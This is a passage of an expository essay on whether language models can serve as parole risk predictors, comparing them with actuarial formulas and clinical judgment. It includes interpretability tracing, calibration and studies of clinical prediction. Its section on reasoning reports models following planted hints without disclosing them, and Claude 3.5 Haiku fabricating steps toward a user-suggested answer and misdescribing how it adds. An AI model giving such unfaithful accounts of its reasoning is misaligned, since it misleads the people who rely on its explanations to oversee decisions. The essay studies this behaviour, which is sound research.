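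### Who chooses the prompt

An officer usually writes the description of Mr. Adams's case that the model receives, and someone else writes the instruction that tells the model what to do with it. Grove, Zald and colleagues required that a mechanical procedure need no expert judgment once developed, so it matters whether the writer settles the wording of the instruction during development or afterwards.

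Suppose an officer enters Mr. Adams's file into the model and gets a risk of 52 percent. She thinks this is too high for a man who is learning a trade, so she adds "Give due weight to his recent progress" and runs the file again. The model returns 35 percent, and she reports that figure to the board. This is clinical judgment, because her opinion decided which of the model's two figures the board saw. It is harder to detect than openly overruling a formula, because the record contains only a model's output. Meehl would have asked how often her changes are right, but nobody can count that unless she also records the runs she discards.

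A board can avoid this by fixing the instruction in advance. A psychologist might spend months writing it, just as Wittman used her judgment to weight the items on her scale. Once the board has tested the instruction on old cases and adopted it for every file, a clerk needs no skill to paste in the description and copy out the answer.

The final test has to use cases that played no part in choosing the instruction. Suppose a psychologist tries ten instructions, each of which would be right 70 percent of the time in the long run. On 100 old cases, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would typically score about 77 percent. In practice their errors would overlap because all ten are tested on the same cases, so the inflation would be smaller. But the top-scoring instruction would still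 tend to look better than it is, much as a fitted regression usually does worse on new people than on those used to fit it.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, show what can happen when people can choose both the model and the prompt. They repeated 37 text-labeling tasks from published social science studies, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task at temperature zero. In one task, the models labeled sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

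The error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, ranged from about 31 percent for the best models to 50 percent for the smallest, compared with 53 percent for labels assigned at random. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one 94.4 percent of the time, so a researcher who wanted a difference could nearly always get it. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction 68.3 percent of the time. With only the seven best models, the researchers could still produce a false difference in 69.7 percent of cases.

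These figures combine the effects of changing the model and changing the prompt, so they don't show the effect of wording alone. When Baumann and colleagues analyzed what predicted wrong conclusions, the prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation they could explain. But those are broad features, and the researchers also found that small changes in wording could greatly change a model's output. They recommend registering models and prompts in advance and reporting the results of every registered combination. A parole board could similarly publish its instruction before the first hearing and use only that one.

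A model given one fixed instruction might have made different predictions under another, equally sensible one. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that rerunning the same prompt cannot show whether it would have. In a small pilot, a language model graded 20 answers twice and gave identical scores. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, and would have been however bad the grading was. Zhu proposes having a model grade the same 210 answers under three paraphrases of the instruction, to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the wording. In a simulation of a model that never varied from run to run, the reliability of a single wording averaged .865. Three paraphrases are too few for a precise estimate, since the middle 90 percent of the simulated studies gave figures from .67 to .99.

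Testing against outcomes can solve part of this problem. If one instruction raises every prisoner's predicted risk by ten points, the ranking stays the same but more prisoners cross the cutoff for refusing parole. The board can correct for that by setting the cutoff on old cases whose outcomes are known, using the instruction it intends to keep.

The description of the case is harder to control because each file may have a different author. A board could require officers to list the facts in a set order under set headings. A stricter template would reduce variation in wording, but it would also make the file more like a points table, leaving less reason to use a language model.

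A prisoner's lawyer could also exploit the model's sensitivity to wording. If the board uses an open-weight model and publishes its instruction, the lawyer can run the model on 50 truthful descriptions of Mr. Adams and submit the one with the lowest predicted risk. Rewording the file would not change the score from a points table, so the lawyer would have to dispute a fact to lower it.

### Coders disagree too

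A defender of language models can reply that formulas also depend on wording, because someone has to turn the file into numbers, as Dawes and colleagues admitted. Suppose Mr. Adams received only a verbal warning for refusing to leave the yard. One clerk might count that as a rule violation, giving him a total of 3, and another might not, giving him a total of 2.

Coders can disagree a good deal. Among the human labels that Baumann and colleagues collected, agreement beyond chance was .86 for classifying the issues in party manifestos, but only .26 and .38 for judging the politeness of messages in two other data sets. A formula that used politeness ratings like these would give consistent results only after one coder's opinion had been entered.

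Either problem can give Mr. Adams two different predictions for the same conduct. Both make the predictions less reliable, and therefore less valid. Researchers can measure either problem by having two people code each file or two people write it, and can reduce it by averaging the results.

Clerks and a language model differ in how the board can settle a disagreement. The board can add a line to the coding manual telling clerks to count written reports but not verbal warnings, then check whether they agree. Mr. Adams can read that line and argue that it is unfair. The board could tell a language model to ignore the order of the facts, but this only adds text to the prompt, and the board would have to test whether it worked.

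A coding disagreement also has limited consequences. A dispute over one violation changes Mr. Adams's total by one point and doesn't affect his points for age and convictions. But rewording a file can alter a language model's whole calculation, and nobody can say beforehand which facts will count for more.

Meehl distinguished gathering facts from combining them. Coders disagree while gathering the facts, and the formula then combines their numbers in the same way for everyone. A language model can give the same conviction more weight in one description of a case than in another, so the inconsistency is in how it combines the facts. Kuncel and colleagues described the same fault in human judges.

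The defender could still say that the model had merely coded the two descriptions differently and then combined the results consistently. With a points table, the board could check this on the completed sheet, but a language model that goes straight from the file to a prediction leaves no comparable record. The board would have such a record if it used the model only to code the facts and a formula to make the prediction.

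## How a model adds 36 and 59, and what it says it did

A language model that goes straight from a file to a prediction produces no scoring sheet. A board could still look for the model's rule in the model's internal calculation, or in the explanation the model writes when asked.

With an open-weight model, the whole calculation is public. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that computing a token takes roughly two operations per weight. Meehl's clerk would therefore need some 6,000 years to compute one token from a model with 100 billion weights, and about 440 years for a model with 7 billion, which is small by current standards.

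She would need far longer to reach the first word of an answer, because she would have to put every token of the prompt through the same steps. A file of 1,000 tokens would take about 440,000 years. These figures leave out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text and adds about 2 percent at 1,000 tokens in a typical model of this size. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) confirms that two operations per weight is a good approximation for large models or short texts.

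A million clerks with no expertise could compute one token in about four hours if they divided the work evenly, so the model passes Meehl's 1954 test in principle. But no person could apply the procedure to a real file. Checking it would also reveal little, because a clerk could confirm that she had multiplied 0.0132 by −1.87 correctly but couldn't tell whether the result had anything to do with Mr. Adams's burglaries. As with a published ensemble of decision trees, people can obtain and run an open-weight model but can't understand it.

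### Tracing a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to make parts of such a calculation understandable. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The model's basic units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each typically responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a substitute that approximately reproduces what the neurons do using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name. If the passages that activate it all concern Texas, for example, the researchers can label it "Texas".

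For a given prompt, the researchers worked out how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses the same method, gives the strength of a link as the feature's activity multiplied by its influence on the next feature. A term in a regression equation is likewise a fact multiplied by a weight, but the influences between features apply only to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues then removed the weak links, grouped related features by hand and drew the rest as a diagram.

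The diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed features in the original model. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

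They used the same method to study how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. The first estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The second handled only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to one for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 is 15. Neither path gives the answer alone, but the number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which is what Haiku answered.

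The researchers then asked Haiku how it had done this. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace had shown a different one. The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation that included their question and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people explain how people add. It learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights that made the right digits more probable. Because these are different processes, nothing guaranteed that Haiku's explanation would match its method.

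Haiku's explanation is wrong about how it got the answer, but someone could still use it to predict the answer, since carrying also gives 95. The difference matters more when the answer is wrong. If the rough estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A person who forgets to carry also gets 85, so someone who trusted Haiku's explanation would look for a forgotten carry when the fault was a poor estimate.

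Researchers still disagree about how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by something like turning a clock hand, as when adding five hours moves it from 9 to 2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reviews these accounts and another, in which models use a collection of rough rules instead of one method, and says that there is still no unified understanding. Other models may also represent carries internally. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trains small programs to detect carries in a model's internal numbers, and treats a digit that is off by one as a sign of a wrong carry.

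### How much tracing can explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, and doesn't explain why. With a parole file, that could leave out much of what the board wants to know, such as why the model gave more attention to a burglary than to a welding course.

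One successful trace looks rather like clinical reasoning. The researchers described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a mild headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The trace contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy which was not named in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders.

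This comes close to a list of weights, but each patient would need a new trace. A similar trace may also be much less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was weighing one diagnosis against another.

Two later papers, *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), make tracing less laborious by automating the labeling of features, which researchers had done largely by hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces a different technique. It measures which internal activity makes a model more likely to produce each token in its vocabulary, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This can reveal concepts that are ready to appear in the model's output, even if they never do.

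Only a small number of these concepts are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They concluded that models can report a small part of their processing but cannot report a much larger part. If so, a model's explanation may be right about some steps and leave out most of the others. None of these techniques produces instructions that a clerk could follow to get from a parole file to a prediction.

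### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Haiku explained its sum after answering. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text is called a chain of thought. Since this text affects the answer, a board might expect it to show what decided the case.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether it mentions the remark in its reasoning. A parole file could contain a similar hint. An officer might write "I expect him back within a year", and the model might follow that opinion while citing only the man's convictions in its reasoning.

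Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not evidence that the model disclosed the hint.

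Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. When the hint was a suggestion the model could agree with, the rate across all models was 53.9 percent.

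In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. A prisoner who received only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

These rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Relying on single runs is also a problem, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for answers that vary from run to run. Young set the temperature to zero but used a hosted service, where rounding can still change an answer. If rounding made a model switch to the hinted option, the hint would not have influenced it, but the test would still count its reasoning as unfaithful for not acknowledging the hint.

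The problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs of it in models' answers to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends it differently each time. Suppose a board asks whether Mr. Adams is a higher risk than Mr. Brown, then whether Mr. Brown is a higher risk than Mr. Adams. If the model says yes both times, citing Mr. Adams's burglaries first and Mr. Brown's youth second, at least one of its arguments isn't a full account of how it compares the men. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

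Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's internal computation in one case of unfaithful reasoning. A user had suggested an answer to a math problem, and Haiku worked backward from that answer to find steps that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written working consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, Haiku correctly calculated 8 whatever the user had suggested.

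### Explanations that predict the next answer

An explanation can be useful without describing the calculation if it helps people predict how the model will treat other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two facts, both with and without the explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

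gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, it removes 20 percent of the errors, so the gain is 0.04 / 0.20 = 20 percent.

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on which model wrote the explanations. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants also predicted a model's answers more accurately and more confidently when they had its explanations.

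That confidence is sometimes misplaced. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

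Explanations can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how well models could identify changes to a text that would change their own decisions. Larger models did better, but one prompting method produced explanations that agreed more with human reasoning and less with what caused the model's decisions.

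Mayne and colleagues' test measures whether an explanation predicts a model's behavior. Haiku's explanation about carrying would do well on it, because anyone who believed it would predict the next sum correctly. A prisoner might reasonably care more about this kind of prediction than about the calculation. If the model's explanation is that his age counted against him, he wants to know whether its answer would have been different if he had been older.

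Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to Goldberg's work by comparing the weights a model reported with the weights it used. They trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each person had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, but the training examples showed only the choices. The researchers used regression to estimate the model's weights from its later choices, much as Goldberg had done with his psychologists. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

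The reported weights correlated .54 with the estimated ones. The correlation was only .10 for a copy of the model without this training, so the reports weren't just guesses about what most people want in a condo. After practice in reporting the weights for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half rose to .74. GPT-4o could therefore report its own weights with some accuracy, but a parole board would get a more accurate answer by running the regression than by asking the model.

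### Psychologists misdescribe their reasoning too

A defender of language models can reply that people also give wrong accounts of their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In some of the experiments they reviewed, something influenced people's responses without their realizing it, much as the hints influenced the models.

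Doctors also seem to have limited insight into how they make decisions. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at recognizing the policy they had stated than the one researchers had derived statistically from their behavior. In *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, an interview study, half of the clinicians said their decisions relied on unconscious processes, and they often struggled to say what had influenced them.

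*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimistic view of introspection with that of K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that people's reports of their thinking are a rich source of data when combined with other evidence. The same could be true of a language model's reports, and Plunkett and colleagues' correlation of .54 fits this more moderate view.

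The reply answers anyone who trusts a psychologist's explanations but rejects a model because its explanations are unreliable. It doesn't show that the model has an explicit rule. If both the psychologist and the model can be wrong about the reasons for their predictions, the board has to check both accounts against the actual predictions. A model's stated reasons therefore belong with clinical judgment, which Meehl left broad enough to cover decisions that a specialist can't clearly explain. Whatever the model writes afterward, its calculation belongs with mechanical prediction because it follows fixed steps that anyone with the weights can run.

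A chain of thought is both a step in the model's calculation and an account of how it reached its answer. The model computes its next token from this text, so researchers can alter the text to see whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. How much this changed the answers varied considerably from task to task. The text may still omit the main reason Mr. Adams seemed a high risk.

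This is a problem if a board copies the model's reasons into its decision letter. Laqueur and Copus found GPT-5's justifications unreliable in their parole study, even though its predictions were good. If the letter tells Mr. Adams that his two burglaries decided the outcome, he could fairly ask the board to remove them from the file, run the model again and tell him whether the prediction changed.

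## Predicting rearrest and illness without training on those outcomes

In 2022, Laqueur and Copus trained an ensemble on the arrest records of 4,168 parolees. If Mr. Adams had asked why his burglaries counted against him, they could have shown him how many earlier parolees with similar records were arrested again. OpenAI could not do this for GPT-5, because nobody fitted its weights to the records of released prisoners. GPT-5 therefore seems to lack the weights derived from outcomes that actuarial prediction needs, yet it has predicted rearrest well.

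### What training corrects

In the first and longest stage of training, the training program penalizes the model for each token it predicts badly:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "Within a year he was back in prison", and the model has processed it up to "was". The penalty is 1.61 if the model gives "back" a probability of 0.2, and 0.92 if it gives 0.4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.

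Over many passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. If "back" comes next in 36 of every 100 such passages, the best probability for it is 0.36. A language model's weights therefore come from trillions of recorded outcomes, but those outcomes are tokens. The model learns how often people write that a parolee returned to prison, which can be very different from how often parolees return.

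Suppose 100 men leave prison and the police rearrest 36 of them. The local newspaper runs stories about 18 of the arrests and two features about men who have stayed out of trouble. In those 20 stories, 90 percent of the men are rearrested. A model trained only on the newspaper would learn the 90 percent figure. If its training text also included the prison service's annual report, that text would contain the correct figure of 36 percent, but nothing in the training procedure determines which figure will affect the model's answer about Mr. Adams.

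In later stages of training, people or another language model rate the model's answers, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. For medical systems the raters may be clinicians, according to KevinMD's *The limits of large language models in clinical practice* (2026), an opinion article. A rater can judge whether an assessment of Mr. Adams is clear and sensible, but she can't wait three years to find out whether it was right. This stage therefore makes the model more like a copy of its raters, as Goldberg's equations were of their judges.

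Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check. These answers are real outcomes, but unusual ones, because the problem fully determines them, whereas a parole file doesn't determine whether a man will be arrested. A model could be excellent at algebra and still be bad at estimating the probability of his arrest. In *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (2024), Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems similarly argue that tests that score only whether a model's likeliest answer is correct cannot show how well it measures uncertainty about an outcome.

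Researchers can fine-tune a language model by training it further on past cases with known outcomes. Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, studied both fine-tuned models and models that received only a prompt. The weights of a model fine-tuned on recorded diagnoses are derived from outcomes in much the same sense as a regression's. The harder case is "zero-shot" prediction, in which a model gets only a prompt, with no examples and no further training.

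### Second-hand statistics

Dawes, Faust and Meehl required an actuarial method to rest on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome, but they didn't specify who had to establish them. A defender of language models can argue that criminologists have already established how age and earlier convictions relate to rearrest, and that the model learned their results in training. Similarly, an insurer that borrows another country's life table is still using recorded deaths. Wittman's weights also came from earlier publications, though not from measured rates. Recht seems to favor a broad reading, since he remarks that people once called actuarial methods machine learning and now call them AI.

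The best evidence for this argument comes from *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), which applies to language models the method Goldberg applied to psychologists. The researchers generated 20,000 imaginary people with random values for 19 known risk factors, described each person in sentences, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the person's risk of a stroke within ten years. They then fitted a linear regression to each model's answers. Real patients' outcomes could have affected the regressions' weights only through what the models had learned from text.

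The researchers tested these copies on real people from a British health database, alongside the Revised Framingham Stroke Risk Profile, an established formula fitted to recorded strokes. They used the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs in which a method gives the higher risk to the person who has a stroke first. The copy of Claude scored .713 and the copy of Gemini .712. Neither differed significantly from the Framingham formula, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gap of more than about .003 either way. The copies' weights ranked people as well as weights from an outcome study, at least in a population that neither had been fitted to.

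Strokes are a favorable case, though, because doctors have studied the same risk factors for decades and blood pressure indicates much the same risk in London as in Massachusetts. Rearrest depends partly on local policing, and the published studies of it disagree more and cover fewer places. The models may also have learned the Framingham formula itself, which is public. If so, the result shows that they can apply it, which is useful but less impressive than working out the weights from scattered evidence.

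A stronger objection than any of these is that a language model's predictions may rest on interpretations nobody has tested. Dawes, Faust and Meehl refused to call a program "actuarial" if it printed an experienced clinician's interpretations, because nobody had checked them against outcomes. A language model's training text mixes such interpretations with research, and OpenAI can't say whether a prediction about Mr. Adams draws more on criminology research or on crime fiction. The makers of the Framingham formula can say which people its weights came from.

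In the strict sense, a language model that receives only a prompt has no weights derived from rearrest outcomes. A board could still build an actuarial table from the model's scores by recording how many men with each score were later arrested. The link between score and arrest would then rest on the board's records, not the model's weights.

### GPT-5 and 113 parole hearings

In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus tested zero-shot prediction by giving seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asking them to assess each man's risk of rearrest. They compared these assessments with those of a machine-learning model trained on about 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables, apparently their 2022 ensemble or a close variant of it. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the trained model did.

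The paper's title proposes a mixed category. Laqueur and Copus argue that language models resemble actuarial methods because they combine information algorithmically, and resemble clinicians because they bring general knowledge to a case and can give reasons for a prediction. They say actuarial methods usually need structured data, miss rare details such as Professor Glotz's broken leg, do poorly when outcome records are scarce, and can't justify a prediction in an individual case. GPT-5's result supports the comparison with clinicians on general knowledge. The comparison is weaker on giving reasons, because Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's justifications did not reliably explain its predictions.

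A sample of 113 is small for comparing two methods. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the share of pairs in which the man who was later arrested got a higher predicted risk than the man who was not. The 2022 ensemble's AUC was 79 percent. If a third of the 113 men were arrested, as in the group the board released in 2015, the measured AUC of a method with a true AUC of 79 percent would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If two equally good methods had chance errors of this size, correlated at .5, the gap between their measured AUCs would also have a standard deviation of about 5 points. GPT-5's lead would then have to be nearly 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

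Laqueur and Copus also tried seven language models, so if a model beat the baseline, part of its lead may be due to chance. The same problem arises when an instruction is chosen because it did best on old cases. A board should want to see GPT-5 repeat the result on new hearings before relying on it.

The two methods also used different data. A transcript contains what the man said about his crime, his plans and his family, along with the commissioners' questions. The administrative variables include his age, sentence and record. Meehl's question was about a formula and a clinician with the same information. In the older studies, any extra information belonged to the clinicians, who usually lost anyway. GPT-5 may have won because it combined facts well or because the transcripts contained facts that the ensemble never had, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

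One other study suggests that the transcripts mattered. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used data on defendants whose cases went to different judges, and gave the language model only the facts that the trial had recorded in columns. The researchers thought its general knowledge might still help, because so many people have studied and written about recidivism. But the language model's judgments explained nothing beyond what the researchers could already predict from the same facts with a random forest fitted to the recorded outcomes. The language model could still have predicted well by itself.

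GPT-5's training data may also have included the outcomes. If the hearings date from 2012 to 2015, like the releases in the 2022 study, news of any later arrests was online years before OpenAI trained the model. A transcript that names a notorious prisoner could lead the model to recall his arrest instead of predicting it. Few arrests get enough coverage for this, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result, but with only 113 men, even three or four recalled cases would improve the model's measured accuracy. Removing names and places from the transcripts would reduce the risk.

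### Numbers in columns and notes in prose

Hospitals allow much larger tests because they record both the facts about a patient and what happened next. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees fitted to past patients. One task was to predict which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours. The other was to predict which emergency patients at a Boston hospital would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The language models assessed 1,500 randomly chosen patients for each task, at temperature zero.

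The trees predicted much better than the language models, with an AUC of 85 percent at Vanderbilt and 89 percent in Boston. GPT-4 reached 63 and 60 percent, and GPT-3.5 was barely better than guessing. Including as many as five similar patients with known outcomes in the prompt raised GPT-4's AUC by only about a point on each task.

Both language models are now old, and the Vanderbilt task was hard for any model that relies on published knowledge. The data consisted of basic facts, such as age and insurance, and 15 measures from the log of how staff use the electronic patient files. A burst of activity in a patient's file may well mean that he is about to leave, but few people have written about this. The trees could learn the pattern from earlier patients. The researchers also marked missing numbers with −1, which a tree can learn to treat as missing but a language model may treat as a real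 value.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, ran a broader comparison with newer models, again using records from the Boston hospital. They tested the models on structured records, such as repeated blood pressure measurements, and on the notes that doctors and nurses write. For structured records, the strongest competitors were specialized neural networks trained on several thousand patients. For notes, the strongest was GatorTron, a small language model from 2022 that the researchers fine-tuned on patients with known outcomes.

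The table puts these results beside those of Brown and colleagues and one more recent study, from Taiwan. The figures are AUCs in percent.

| What the method predicted | Input | Zero-shot language model | Method fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge within 24 hours, Vanderbilt | Structured | GPT-4: 63 | 85 |
| Intensive care within 24 hours, Boston | Structured | GPT-4: 60 | 89 |
| Death in hospital after a brain hemorrhage, Taiwan | Structured | GPT-5.3 Instant: 87 | 91 |
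| Death in hospital, Boston | Structured | GPT-5: 81 | 94 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Boston | Structured | GPT-5: 66 | 83 |
| Death in hospital, Boston | Notes from the first 24 hours | GPT-5: 90 | 88 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Boston | Discharge notes | GPT-5: 86 | 76 |

The fitted method did better in every row with structured data, while GPT-5 did better where the input was notes. This fits the parole result, where GPT-5 had transcripts and its competitor had structured data.

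Of the two rows for notes, the one for readmission is more convincing. The test set for early notes contained 200 patients, of whom 20 died. The best language model, DeepSeek-R1, led GatorTron by less than 3 points, which could easily be chance with so few deaths. For readmission, the lead was about 10 points with 53 positive cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. GatorTron is also small by current standards, with 345 million weights against 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. A large language model fine-tuned on the same patients might have beaten both.

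The table omits a higher GPT-5 score, 97.6 percent for deaths in hospital, because it came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after the patient has left or died. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "deceased", but a summary of a fatal illness still reads differently from a summary of a recovery. Their preprint, first posted in 2024, presented scores like this as predictions of mortality. The published version calls the task document classification and adds the test with early notes, in which the best score fell to about 91. Parole researchers need to watch for the same problem, since a transcript may contain remarks that hint at how the commissioners had already decided.

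It is hard to rule out that the language models saw the test data during training. Researchers around the world use the Boston records after accepting conditions, and the developers of the largest models don't publish their training text. The preprint lists web text and human feedback as training data for the DeepSeek models and has no entry for GPT-4o. Exposure could also have helped GatorTron, on the other side of the comparison, because its developers trained it on notes from the same hospital. In the study by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4 did slightly worse on the Boston records than on Vanderbilt's private ones. The tasks differed, but the result gives no sign that GPT-4 had memorized the Boston patients.

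*ClinicRealm* also reports that GPT-5 predicted less accurately when it received structured records in addition to discharge summaries. For predicting deaths, it scored 97.6 percent with the summaries alone, 81.3 percent with the structured records alone, and 92.0 percent with both. For readmission, adding the structured records lowered its score from 86.3 to 73.8 percent. A regression fitted to enough past patients would learn how much weight to give each source, and could give the weaker one almost none. GPT-5 was not fitted to past patients' outcomes, so it could not learn the weights this way.

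Weaker studies have similar results for structured data. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), logistic regression identified heart disease correctly in 84.1 percent of patients, compared with 66.7 percent for a GPT model given no examples and 60.0 percent for a Gemini model. But the language models were tested on only 30 patients. No whole number of patients out of 30 gives 84.1 percent, so the regression must have had a different test set. The GPT model's score, 20 correct out of 30, is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50 to 84 percent.

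### Calibration

AUC measures only how well a method ranks people by risk. A parole board may also need to know how large a man's risk is. A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among men given a 30 percent risk, about 30 in 100 are arrested.

Suppose a parole board tests a language model on 200 past parolees. The model gives 100 of them a 40 percent risk of rearrest and the other 100 an 80 percent risk. According to the records, 15 men in the first group and 45 in the second were rearrested. The model ranked the groups correctly but greatly overstated both risks. If the board had released only men with a predicted risk below 30 percent, it would have kept all 200 in prison, although the first group's actual rearrest rate was half that limit.

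A method can also be calibrated but useless. Here 60 of the 200 men were arrested, so a clerk who wrote "30 percent" on every file would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped the board choose between any two men.

The Brier score, the average squared error that Laqueur and Copus used for their ensemble, reflects both qualities. Predicting 50 percent for every patient gives a Brier score of .25. In the study by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4 did no better than that on the Vanderbilt task, scoring .251, and GPT-3.5 scored .384. The fitted trees scored .134, and their predicted probabilities matched the observed rates almost perfectly. On the Boston task, GPT-3.5 had an AUC close to chance, yet its Brier score of .06 was much better than GPT-4's .219. When few patients go to intensive care, a method that gives almost everyone a low risk gets a good Brier score even if it doesn't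 distinguish the patients who will go from those who won't.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues, in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), looked at whether a newer model's stated probabilities are usable. The patients were in intensive care in Taiwan after bleeding in the brain. An XGBoost model was trained on data from 1,016 of them. The researchers gave GPT-5.3 Instant the same 18 facts about each of 435 others, 86 of whom died, and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. They used the ChatGPT website in March 2026, so they couldn't identify the exact version.

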